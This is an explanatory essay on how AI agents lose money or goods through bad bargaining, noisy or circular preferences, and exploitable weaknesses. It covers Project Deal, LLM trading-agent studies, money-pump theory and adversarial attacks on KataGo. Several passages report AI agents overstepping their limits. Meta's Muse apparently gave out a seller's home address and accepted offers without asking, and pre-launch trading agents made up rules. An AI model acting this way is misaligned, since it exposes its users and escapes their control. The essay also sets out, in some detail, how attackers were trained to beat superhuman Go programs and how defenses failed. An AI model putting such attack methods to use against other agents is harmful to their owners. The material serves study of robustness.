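The losses in Project Deal, the Anthropic market in which agents sold the folding bike for $38 or $65, were harder to notice than the free PlayStation in the newsroom. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got $100 to spend. Their agents then bargained in Slack without consulting them again.

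Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In the run whose deals were honored, every agent used Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The owners then met and exchanged the goods, and one of them had bought the same snowboard he already owned. In two of the other runs, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5 instead. The comparison of models comes from those two runs, whose deals nobody carried out.

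An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. These are large differences given the median price of $12. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35, partly because it opened at $40 and let the buyer talk it down. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Haiku's losses, like the $13 lamp, are cases of bad bargaining.

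After the trading, participants ranked their results from all four versions without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. People with Opus also didn't report significantly more satisfaction with individual deals. A group of 28 is too small to prove that people can't tell the difference, and participants may have looked less closely at deals they would never have to honor. But they could compare four outcomes, whereas someone who sends an agent to a real market sees only one.

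A loss that nobody notices gives nobody a reason to fix the agent. A buyer who doesn't know that the ruby could have been cheaper won't complain or switch to another agent, and a developer who relies on satisfaction scores will find nothing to fix. Competition could in principle remove weak agents without anyone noticing the losses, if the people using them dropped out of the market, but losing a couple of dollars on a $12 item probably won't ruin many of them. Anthropic noticed the losses because it had run the same market several times. If publishing such comparisons becomes common, users will have a reason to choose stronger models. That would improve the bargaining but wouldn't particularly affect whether the agents' preferences are circular.

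In late September 2026, a Toronto seller who had turned on Muse, Meta's new personal agent, for his Facebook Marketplace listings found out about a deal only after it had gone wrong. Muse had agreed on a price for a keyboard with a buyer, sent the buyer the seller's home address, and told him the seller was there when the seller was out. The buyer left after about 20 minutes. The seller said Muse had also accepted lowball offers without asking him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays his account from the *Guardian*.

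If that is right, the offers were bad bargaining. The loss of privacy was more serious, but it didn't come from exploitation, since the buyer had acted in good faith and wasted his evening. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) traces the incident to a standing permission to answer messages. Sood's *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) reported that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. An obvious fix would be to make the agent ask before it gives out an address, which would make it more deferential. Nobody seems to have published a similar story about Dots, OpenAI's rival personal agents, though small losses by individual users may never reach the news.

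### Trading losses without an exploiter

Every loss in a financial market is measured, so owners should notice losses more easily there, but they may still struggle to learn who, if anyone, caused them. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed two fleets of trading agents that their laboratory had built. Users chose each agent's settings and wrote its strategy, and a language model made the trades.

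The second fleet, which the paper tracks from June to August 2026, traded perpetual futures. These are bets on a price that have no expiry date and that traders can enlarge with borrowed money. By late July the fleet had lost $217,000, but most of its agents were trading play money, and a program filled their orders at live market prices. No other trader saw or took the other side of those orders, so no one could have exploited the agents that placed them.

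Barton and colleagues trace the losses to how much the agents staked and when they got out. The typical position was five times the money behind it, in both calm and volatile markets. In 205 of 6,400 positions, the price moved so far that the system forcibly closed the trade, and these positions account for 74 percent of gross losses. The agents were also bad at keeping gains. In 43 percent of positions, the price moved at least 3 percent in the agent's favor within a day, yet the agents closed about half of those at a loss. Automatically exiting at a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, but not enough to make the fleet profitable. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41 percent of their completed trades, compared with 50 percent for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange.

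Real opponents could have exploited the first fleet, 3,505 agents that traded users' own cryptocurrency in a market of twelve joke tokens for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16 percent of the agents finished in profit. They traded in herds. On March 1, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour, and anyone who had predicted this could have bought first and sold to them. Barton and colleagues don't identify anyone who did. Other losses came from the agents' own errors. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, reports that tests before the launch found agents that made up trading rules.

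The market's operator and the people who supplied it with tokens were the surest winners, because together they took 2.3 percent of every swap, or roughly $460,000 on about $20 million of trading. An agent that bought a token and sold it again at the same price lost about 4.5 percent, since it kept 0.977 × 0.977 = 0.955 of its money. An agent that keeps changing its mind in such a market therefore loses money steadily, much as it would to a money pump, even if no adversary knows anything about its preferences.

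Inconsistent choices may cost an agent nothing when switching is free. Barton and colleagues replayed recorded market situations three times each and required the models to pick a trade. Two Qwen models changed their choice across the repeats in 90 to 95 percent of situations, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 35 percent. All three models picked about as well as chance, so inconsistency made their choices neither better nor worse. The owner of the less consistent models would have had no financial reason in this test to make them more consistent.

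In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested six small and mid-size models on replays of the American stock market, again with no opponent who could respond to them. In 91 runs, none earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to broad investing styles would explain. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile against random stocks from the same sector on the same day, while an agent with no skill would average the 50th. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. With this much noise, an owner with one account can't easily tell bad luck from a flaw in the agent, even with a complete record of gains and losses.

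### Profiting from a predictable trader

Bad trading becomes exploitable when it is regular enough for someone else to predict. In *RetailAgent*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language models decide, interval by interval, whether to hold a stock or stay out. The models' timing was persistently bad, with the stock tending to do worse while they held it than while they stayed out. Shuffling the order of the decisions removed most of the effect, so it came mainly from when the models held the stock rather than how often. A rival could in principle bet against this pattern. The researchers present it as a starting point for studying such exploitation, but they don't report anyone having done it.

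Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put stronger and weaker models in the same simulated market. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds, and their forecasts set the price:

price = (average forecast for the next round + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects a 5 percent interest rate, so the asset is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60. An agent earns up to 1,300 points a round for an accurate forecast and nothing if the forecast is off by more than 7.

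Knowing what the asset is worth doesn't help an agent much in this game if the others don't act on that value. Suppose the asset is worth 60, and one agent keeps forecasting 60 while the other five keep forecasting 70. The average forecast is 68.3, and the price is about 67.9. The five agents miss by about 2 and earn nearly 1,190 points each, while the one that forecast the correct value misses by almost 8 and earns nothing.

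A more capable model doesn't always outscore weaker ones. Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five agents running the weaker Qwen3-14B, which tends to chase rising prices. Gemini began by forecasting 60 but soon switched to predicting what the others would predict, and averaged 535.5 points a round against their 387.9. GPT-5 Mini, in the same position, adapted more cautiously and averaged 320.1 points against the Qwen agents' 405.8.

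Gemini profited by predicting the other agents, and the paper calls this exploitation of less sophisticated counterparts. But each agent earned points for its own accuracy, so no points passed from the Qwen agents to Gemini. The Qwen agents earned only about 18 fewer points a round with Gemini in the market than with GPT-5 Mini, perhaps because Gemini's forecasts made the price swings sharper. In later experiments, researchers have trained opponents to take an agent's money.

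### The Oslo traders and the pricing robot

A much older case is closer to the money pump. Between November 2007 and March 2008, two Norwegian day traders who didn't know each other found the same weakness in a trading robot that the broker Timber Hill ran on the Oslo stock exchange. The robot, which had no language model, offered to buy certain shares at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one, and earned the difference. According to the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), it raised both prices whenever someone bought from it, no matter how few shares they bought.

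In an example with invented numbers, the robot buys shares at 99 kroner and sells them at 101. It raises both prices by 1 krone after each sale and lowers them by 1 after each purchase. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then 10 at 102, 10 at 103 and 10 at 104, paying 104,090 kroner for 1,030 shares. The robot's buying price is now 103. The trader sells it 500 shares at that price and the other 530 at 102, for a total of 105,560 kroner. The robot has its shares back but has lost 1,470 kroner to the trader.

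The traders chose shares that few other people were trading and finished each round within minutes, before anyone could interfere. They sometimes lost money, but together they made about 400,000 kroner before fees. The pattern was easy to learn. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," one of them told a Norwegian newspaper, as quoted in Information Age. A lower court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010. An appeals court acquitted them the next year, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2012, partly because the men had traded openly and given no false information.

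The trades form a circle, and Timber Hill's robot accepted each one under its own rule. Whether this was a money pump depends on how one interprets the price changes. A dealer has good reason to raise its price after a purchase, because the buyer may know something. On that interpretation, the robot was updating its estimate of what the shares were worth. Its aim of earning the difference between two prices was coherent throughout. The circle came from a flaw in its strategy, which gave a purchase of 10 shares as much weight as a purchase of 1,000 and so could be exploited.

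This case also goes further along the causal chain from exploitation to coherence than any other here. The traders profited, the exchange's alarms went off, and Timber Hill dropped the rule that moved its prices after every trade, whatever the trade's size. The repair changed only that one pricing rule, and the firm might reasonably have kept the rule. The court observed that accepting such losses as a cost of automated trading can be a sound business decision if a better program would cost more than the flaw.

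### The missing money pump

There seems to be no published case of someone draining a deployed AI agent of money or goods by exploiting a cycle in its preferences. Anthropic staff spent months trying to get the better of Claudius, and reporters who were good at it spent three weeks. They succeeded by pressing it for discounts, inventing rules and forging documents. If a series of swaps had been an easier way to empty the refrigerator, one of them might well have found it.

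Neither shop gave customers much chance to exploit a cycle in the agent's preferences, because Claudius sold snacks and didn't routinely take goods in exchange. The participants in Project Deal weren't trying to exploit one another. The cryptocurrency market allowed endless swapping, and its agents had real money to lose, but Barton and colleagues studied risk and timing and do not report a test for preference cycles. A swindler who can get everything free with a forged PDF also has no reason to work out an agent's preferences. And a victim might notice only a series of small fees and poor prices, or might prefer not to publish the loss.

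So the lack of cases is fair evidence that preference cycles haven't been a major source of losses so far, but weak evidence that agents don't have them. To find out, someone has to look for the cycles directly and then try to make money from them.

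## Whether anyone can profit from a model's inconsistent preferences

Language models do make circular choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked models which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman.

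A model that sometimes changes its answer will produce a few circles like this by chance. To test whether chance alone could explain such circles, Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models (ones anybody can download and run) four tasks: picking the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice, the larger American city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings.

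If the answers came from one ranking plus random noise, a model would be at least as reliable about items far apart in the ranking as about close neighbors. Suppose it picks A over B 80 percent of the time, and B over C 80 percent of the time. It should then pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. If it does so only 60 percent of the time, it falls short by 0.2:

shortfall = (the larger of the A-over-B and B-over-C rates) − (the A-over-C rate), or 0 if that is negative

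Chawla and colleagues averaged this shortfall over all sets of three items, then worked out how large the average would be under noise alone. To do this, they scored each item by how often it won and fitted a curve giving the chance of winning for each gap in scores. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell as the gap widened. They used it to simulate each model's answers 1,000 times.

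The real shortfall was larger than noise could explain in every model and every task, even within a single wording and order. The excess was only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, compared with 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. A shortfall can also occur without a circle. In the 80-80-60 example, the model still favors A over B, B over C and A over C, so a trader has nothing to exploit. The test rules out a single noisy ranking, but it doesn't measure how many circles a trader could use.

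Chawla and colleagues think a model has several internally consistent rankings and draws each answer from one of them. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to place Denver 41st of the 50 cities in its main ranking but third in two others. In most cases, several rankings together predicted a model's choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did.

### Why single choices look consistent

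Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, got more reassuring results. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk, and reply with a single letter. A model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, and the scores determine the chance of each reply:

chance of A = exp(score of A / T) / [exp(score of A / T) + exp(score of B / T)]

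Here T is the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to describe a "random-utility" chooser, who gives each option a fixed utility, adds random noise to each, and picks the option with the highest total. A model's preferences within one prompt can't be circular, because its scores are numbers and numbers can always be ranked.

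The formula doesn't guarantee that scores from separate prompts agree, so Buchanan and Foster tested whether they do by using sets of three portfolios, offered two at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent in 86 percent of the sets that tested consistency. The other eleven models were consistent in at least 96 percent, and four of those were consistent in 100 percent.

Both papers can be right. Buchanan and Foster count a set as consistent if the model favors A over C at all, so the 80-80-60 pattern passes their test and fails the stricter one. Their portfolios also differ in only two numbers, which a model can weigh by a fixed rule, while jokes have no such rule. Both papers tested Gemma 4 31B, which was consistent in 97 percent of the portfolio sets but had shortfalls that exceeded noise in all four of the other tasks.

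A seller might find it easier to exploit how models react to a menu of options. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, the odds of choosing one of those two over the other shifted in every model. Several models also chose between identical portfolios almost entirely by position. Buchanan and Foster consider this position bias harmless because the model ends up with the same portfolio either way. That is true when the choice is free, but a trader could charge the model for swapping one portfolio for an identical one. They didn't test whether the bias would persist if there were a fee.

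Longer reasoning may make models' preferences more consistent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites a study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the four axioms, but substantially fewer when models reasoned before answering. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for trade-offs. They offered models points for picking the number 3 and, in most versions, attached a threat of varying intensity to that choice, such as shutdown or deletion. Only 5 of 48 combinations of model and scenario showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 26 showed no trade-off. Those 26 are weak evidence of incoherence, because a model that cares only about points would also ignore every threat.

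### Goldstein's argument that circles are unavoidable

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that scaling up language models won't remove their circular preferences. A language model picks the words most likely to come next, and Goldstein thinks this process can't reliably imitate an agent picking the action it expects to be best.

In his example, a model is unsure which ranking of three actions fits the text so far. It gives A-B-C a probability of 40 percent, and B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A 20 percent each. Asked to choose between A and B, it adds the probabilities of the rankings that put A above B, gets 60 percent, and answers A. It also picks B over C and C over A, each with 60 percent, so its preferences form a cycle, as the majority votes of a company board can. If the model samples its answers at random instead of always giving the likeliest one, it can contradict itself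 whenever more than one ranking has a nonzero probability.

The same thing happens with bets. Suppose A and B can't both happen. A model's most likely answer might be "30 percent" for the probability of A, "40 percent" for B, and "30 percent" for A or B. It would then pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A happens and $40 for the same bet on B, and sell the same bet on A or B for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses $40.

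Goldstein assumes that the model's answers to different questions reflect one underlying view of the world, and that it remains uncertain about preferences. Even with these assumptions, he shows only that circles can happen. A model that gave one ranking a 60 percent probability, and always gave its most likely answer, would follow that ranking in every pair. He accepts that how often circles occur depends on how much the possible rankings differ. Chawla and colleagues' results suggest that the rankings differ a good deal for several models, at least on jokes and moral dilemmas.

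He also describes how the model could avoid being exploited. It answers each question from scratch, but if its earlier answers stay in the conversation, it can take them into account. After picking A over B and B over C, it can stay consistent by picking A over C. This weakens his proposal that people could use money pumps to strip a dangerous AI of its resources, because an AI capable enough to be dangerous would probably keep a record of its trades.

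### What noise costs without a circle

Random choices can be expensive even for an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. Suppose the shopkeeper is indifferent between two lamps, and a trader keeps offering to swap one for the other for a fee of f dollars. If its choices follow the random-utility formula, then

chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + exp(f / t))

where t is the size of the noise in dollars. With a fee of $0.50 and noise of $1, the chance is 1 / (1 + 1.65), or about 0.38. A hundred offers cost the shopkeeper about 100 × 0.38 × $0.50 = $19, and it has gained nothing.

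The trader would make the most with a fee of $1.28. The shopkeeper would accept only 22 percent of the time, but would lose about $28 over a hundred offers. This maximum loss is proportional to the noise, t, so if t were 1 cent, the shopkeeper would lose at most about 28 cents over a hundred offers.

If the shopkeeper's preferences form a circle as strong as the one in Goldstein's example, it takes the next item 60 percent of the time when the swap is free. With a fee of $0.50, it accepts 48 percent of the time and loses about $24 over a hundred offers, only $5 of which comes from the circle.

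The owner could stop the losses from noise by making the model always give its most likely answer. The shopkeeper without circular preferences would then refuse to pay any fee. The one with circular preferences would accept every swap priced at 40 cents and lose $40 over a hundred offers. The two problems therefore need different fixes, and removing the noise may make the circular preferences easier to exploit.

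Real models differ greatly in how noisy their choices are. Leaving position bias aside, Buchanan and Foster's estimates imply that when one portfolio is worse than another by the equivalent of one percentage point of return, Gemma 4 31B picks the worse one about 19 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 49 percent. Llama still got a perfect score on their test of whether a model prefers clearly better portfolios, because the test only checks which portfolio the model is more likely to pick. These models had to answer at once, so the figures may overstate the noise in an agent that can think first.

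### How much money a purchase record exposes

Economists can calculate from an agent's past purchases how much a trader could have gained from its inconsistencies. The money pump index is the share of the agent's spending that the trader could have kept, and for the shop's two weeks of restocking it was 25 percent. Kader adds a third purchase to the example, which for the shop would be $15 in week three for one bulb, one battery and three fuses. The index is 12.5 percent for the circle between weeks two and three, and 20 percent for the circle through all three weeks. The three values average about 19 percent, and this average is a common summary of how inconsistent a buyer is.

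Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, measure the total in dollars instead. Their trader sells the agent each basket when the agent wants it, and buys the same baskets in whatever order is cheapest:

total money pump = (what the agent paid) − (the lowest cost of the same baskets, bought one per week in any order)

In the shop example, the trader would buy the second basket in week one for $8, the third in week two for $8, and the first in week three for $12. That comes to $28, while the shopkeeper paid $35, so the total money pump is $7. The trader needs some stock to begin with but ends with the same amount. It doesn't have to foresee each week's prices and purchases. Lanier and colleagues prove that, in the long run, it can earn the same average profit if it knows only how often each price and each basket comes up.

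They also prove that the total is the least value, measured in money, that the agent could be wasting, whatever its tastes. The shopkeeper would have spent its $35 with or without a trader nearby, so the $7 is a cost of buying the baskets in the wrong weeks. An owner has a reason to correct that mistake even if nobody is exploiting it.

The total is a broader measure than the index. If a shopkeeper buys two fuses in a week when they cost $2 each and one in a week when they cost $1, the total money pump is $1, because swapping the quantities would have cost $4 instead of $5. The index counts no contradiction, because two fuses would have cost $2 in the second week and the shopkeeper spent only $1.

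A trader could have extracted very little from an older model in a test of this kind. Andrews describes a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods. On average, its choices were consistent if one ignored alternatives that would have saved it less than about 0.3 percent of its budget, a smaller share than for people in comparable experiments. But with two goods and few budgets, a buyer has few opportunities to contradict itself. Andrews also cites Wen's finding that telling a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist, made its choices substantially less consistent. Businesses often give their agents such instructions.

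### What a trader would need

Chadwick and colleagues observed in 2025, according to Andrews, that Dutch books and money pumps can exploit language models' inconsistent answers directly. Making a steady profit from a deployed agent is harder. The trader has to know of a cycle in the agent's preferences and be able to repeat its offers, and the agent has to forget the earlier ones. Each swap has to bring in more than it costs to carry out, and no rival can be offering the same swaps for less.

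Finding a circle takes work, because fifty items make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, and a shop's agent is unlikely to answer thousands of hypothetical questions. A trader could question its own copy of an open-weight model, but the deployed agent has different instructions and may choose differently. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated models' preferences from 15 standard tests, then had them play three games that set private gain against the common good. The test results didn't consistently predict play, though behavior in one game helped predict behavior in another. A trader would therefore probably learn more by watching an agent trade than by giving it a questionnaire.

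An agent can easily defend itself by checking its records, which would show that it is about to buy back the lamp it gave up an hour ago. But the trader may not need to exploit the same agent twice. Thousands of agents can run on one model, and a circle of trades that works on one of them may work on the rest. The trader could take each agent around the circle once, gaining $3 each time, before any of them had a history worth checking.

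The swaps also have to be cheap. If delivery costs $2 each time, the shopkeeper must prefer each item to the one before by more than $2, which rules out weak preferences like those in the noise example. Digital goods cost less to move, although the joke-token market charged a fee of 2.3 percent on every swap.

### How competition protects inconsistent buyers

A trader who profits by leading someone with inconsistent preferences through a circle of trades will attract rivals. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that in a competitive market no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. This holds even for a broad class of consumers whose preferences change over time and who misjudge their own future behavior.

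Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, illustrates the theorem with a shortsighted consumer. She is due to get 3 units of goods today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Each day she gives later days half as much weight as the current day, and she wrongly expects to be more patient tomorrow. A trader without rivals offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 instead, which she considers just as good, so she accepts. The next day she is impatient again and swaps her remaining 1.46 and 1.46 for 1.84 and 0.92. She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, less on every day than she was originally due.

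If traders compete, she gets 3, 1.5 and 1.5 in the first trade, then swaps the last two for 2 and 1, which puts her back where she began. Any trader who tried to keep a profit would have lost her business to one who kept less.

The theorem counts against the claim that exploitation makes agents coherent. Economists have long argued similarly that people with inconsistent preferences would go bankrupt and stop mattering to the economy. But where competition protects such people, they don't go bankrupt and have no losses to learn from. A market full of inconsistent AI agents might likewise contain no money pumps, so the lack of known money pumps is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems.

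But agent markets may not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that a consumer values a plan by adding up separate values for each day. Such a consumer is consistent on any given day and changes her mind only between days. The shopkeeper has circular preferences at a single moment, so the theorem doesn't cover it. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that changing tastes generally leave a consumer open to a money pump, and proposes another condition that would protect her. The basic reasoning still seems to apply to the shopkeeper, because two traders both offering a clock would bid the fee down.

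Rivals can undercut a seller only if the agent hears from both. Agents in Anthropic's Project Deal could shop around, but an agent haggling in a private chat may have only one seller, and rivals can't undercut a price they don't see. When trading is costly, money pumps are plausible only against agents with wrong beliefs about their own future behavior, according to an earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004). A model that draws on different rankings on different occasions might well have such beliefs.

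Competition also does much less to limit the profit from noisy choices. In Laibson's figures, going from 10 sellers to a million cuts the markup by only about two-thirds when buyers judge products with random errors that follow a bell curve. Markups persist because some buyers still overrate each seller's product. Noisy agents could keep overpaying even in a market crowded enough to drive the profit from preference circles to almost nothing.

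Trading at fair prices can leave the shortsighted consumer worse off. If she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5, competitive trading still takes her to 3, 2 and 1. By her own standards on each of the three days, this is worse than not trading, although no trader has profited from her.

Rival sellers also don't always have a reason to warn the owner of a careless purchasing agent. Laibson's example is a $30 printer that uses about $2,400 worth of ink in four years. A competitor could advertise an honest price, but customers who understood the ink costs would do better to buy the cheap printer and avoid the expensive ink where they could. Explaining those costs makes customers less profitable for every seller, so the owner may have to discover the agent's losses without help from the market.

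## Game agents that are superhuman and still beatable

Exploitation should be most likely to repair agents in competitive games, where the goal is fixed, every loss is recorded, and training corrects weaknesses automatically. Many of the strongest game programs learn by self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of themselves. When one side finds a weakness in the other, it wins more games, and further training teaches the program to avoid the mistake. Even millions of such games can leave a program with weaknesses that are easy to exploit. Researchers have beaten a superhuman Go program in nearly every game, using an opponent that loses to amateurs.

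### How self-play leaves gaps

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network takes a position, picks out promising moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. A search then tries those moves and runs the network on the resulting positions. Wu describes the training loop in a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The network plays better with search than alone, so the program plays itself with search switched on, and the network learns to predict that stronger play. The improved network makes the search stronger,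 and the loop repeats.

The loop corrects the network only in positions that the program's own games reach. Suppose the network wrongly rates a certain shape as safe. Both sides use that network in self-play, and the search concentrates on moves the network ranks highly, which don't include attacks on a shape it rates as safe. The shape therefore survives, and no loss ever corrects the rating, which remains a guess based on more common shapes.

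Average results don't reveal the gap either. Suppose the shape turns up in 1 of every 10,000 games, and the side that builds it always loses. With the flaw corrected, the program would win at most one more game in 10,000, too few to show up in its rating. But an opponent that can steer every game toward the shape will win every time.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) sets out theoretical reasons to hope that Go programs would be hard to exploit, before describing its attack. Idealized versions of self-play provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But a program that learns only to beat its latest version can go in circles, like a rock-paper-scissors player who moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Other researchers had argued that such circles become rare in games like Go as players get stronger, so a program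 that beats the best players should also beat weak ones.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker with an algorithm much like KataGo's, with two main changes. First, the attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and learned only from its own moves, since its task was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Second, when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

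An attacker that starts with random moves loses every game against a strong program and learns little. The researchers therefore started it against an early, weak version of KataGo, whose entire training history is public. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search further ahead.

Their first attacker used only 0.13 percent of the computing power that went into KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo with search switched off. It got KataGo to pass when the attacker was ahead on points, then passed too, which ended the game. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. The rule was a narrow patch, a repair that stops one observed way of losing without changing the agent's preferences in general.

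Training an attacker against the patched program produced a different attack. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Researchers call this the cyclic attack because of the ring, and the name is unrelated to cyclic preferences.

The ring attack beats the unpatched version of KataGo less often when KataGo searches more, but it still wins most games. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human, and the attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the attack won 72 percent of 50 games.

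Yet the attacker is bad enough at Go that amateurs beat it, although it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but among players rather than among one player's preferences. In the games the attacker won, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

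The result also sets a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If the players swap colors evenly, neither can guarantee winning more than half the games. KataGo won only 2.7 percent of its games at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473 wins per game, out of a maximum of 0.5.

Two other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win no games against such programs, and the attacker was planning for KataGo's replies instead of theirs. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues had earlier trained an opponent that beat a replica of DeepMind's AlphaZero in 90 percent of games without search and 65 percent at 800 visits.

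People were better at carrying the attack over to other programs. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt. So someone can find a weakness in a program that is open to inspection and use it on one that isn't. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, but apparently none had exploited this weakness before an attacker trained for the purpose revealed it.

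### Three defenses against the ring attack

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of making the programs harder to beat. They trained new attackers against each defended program, and most of these attackers found another version of the ring attack. The table gives each attacker's results and the computing power used to train it, as a share of that used to train its target.

| Target | Attack | Target's visits | Attacker's wins | Training cost |
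|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | "gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
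| Same | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | separately trained ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New program with a vision transformer | retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues had put the cost of the original attack at 14 percent, because they estimated KataGo's training cost differently.)

Wu introduced the first defense in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings in them, at first 0.08 percent and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. But after more training against the improved program, the attacker won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wu kept adding positions, including ones from the newer attacks, but Tseng and colleagues continued to find attackers that worked.

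One of those attackers used the "gift" attack, which involves no ring. KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the defenses, KataGo's developer suggested that the network makes this mistake because the repetition rule almost never affects who wins and similar shapes are usually harmless. The network's estimates in these positions don't change when the rule does, so it seems not to have learned that the rule matters there.

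The second defense was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the attacker, and the rest were ordinary self-play. With a modest amount of search, each new version usually beat every attacker it had already met, but the next attacker often beat it with a slightly different ring.

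The arms race did help. The separately trained attacker in the table won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. But finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, and the final program lost 66 percent of games to the KataGo it had started from. Tseng and colleagues knowingly accepted some loss of ordinary strength, which a company selling a Go program might not do.

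The third defense changed the network's design. KataGo's network was mainly convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighboring points, and Wu had suggested that such a network might evaluate groups by a local rule that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained one from scratch by self-play, and it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. It still lost 78 percent of games to a retrained ring attacker. The high compute figure in the table is misleading here, because the transformer took little computing power to train and the figure includes training the original attacker. Retraining that attacker took less computing power than training the transformer.

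Amateurs almost always find the simple defense against all these ring attacks, which is to capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the programs fail to learn this because of self-play, since a program that plays only its equals may settle on a way of judging groups that its opponents never test.

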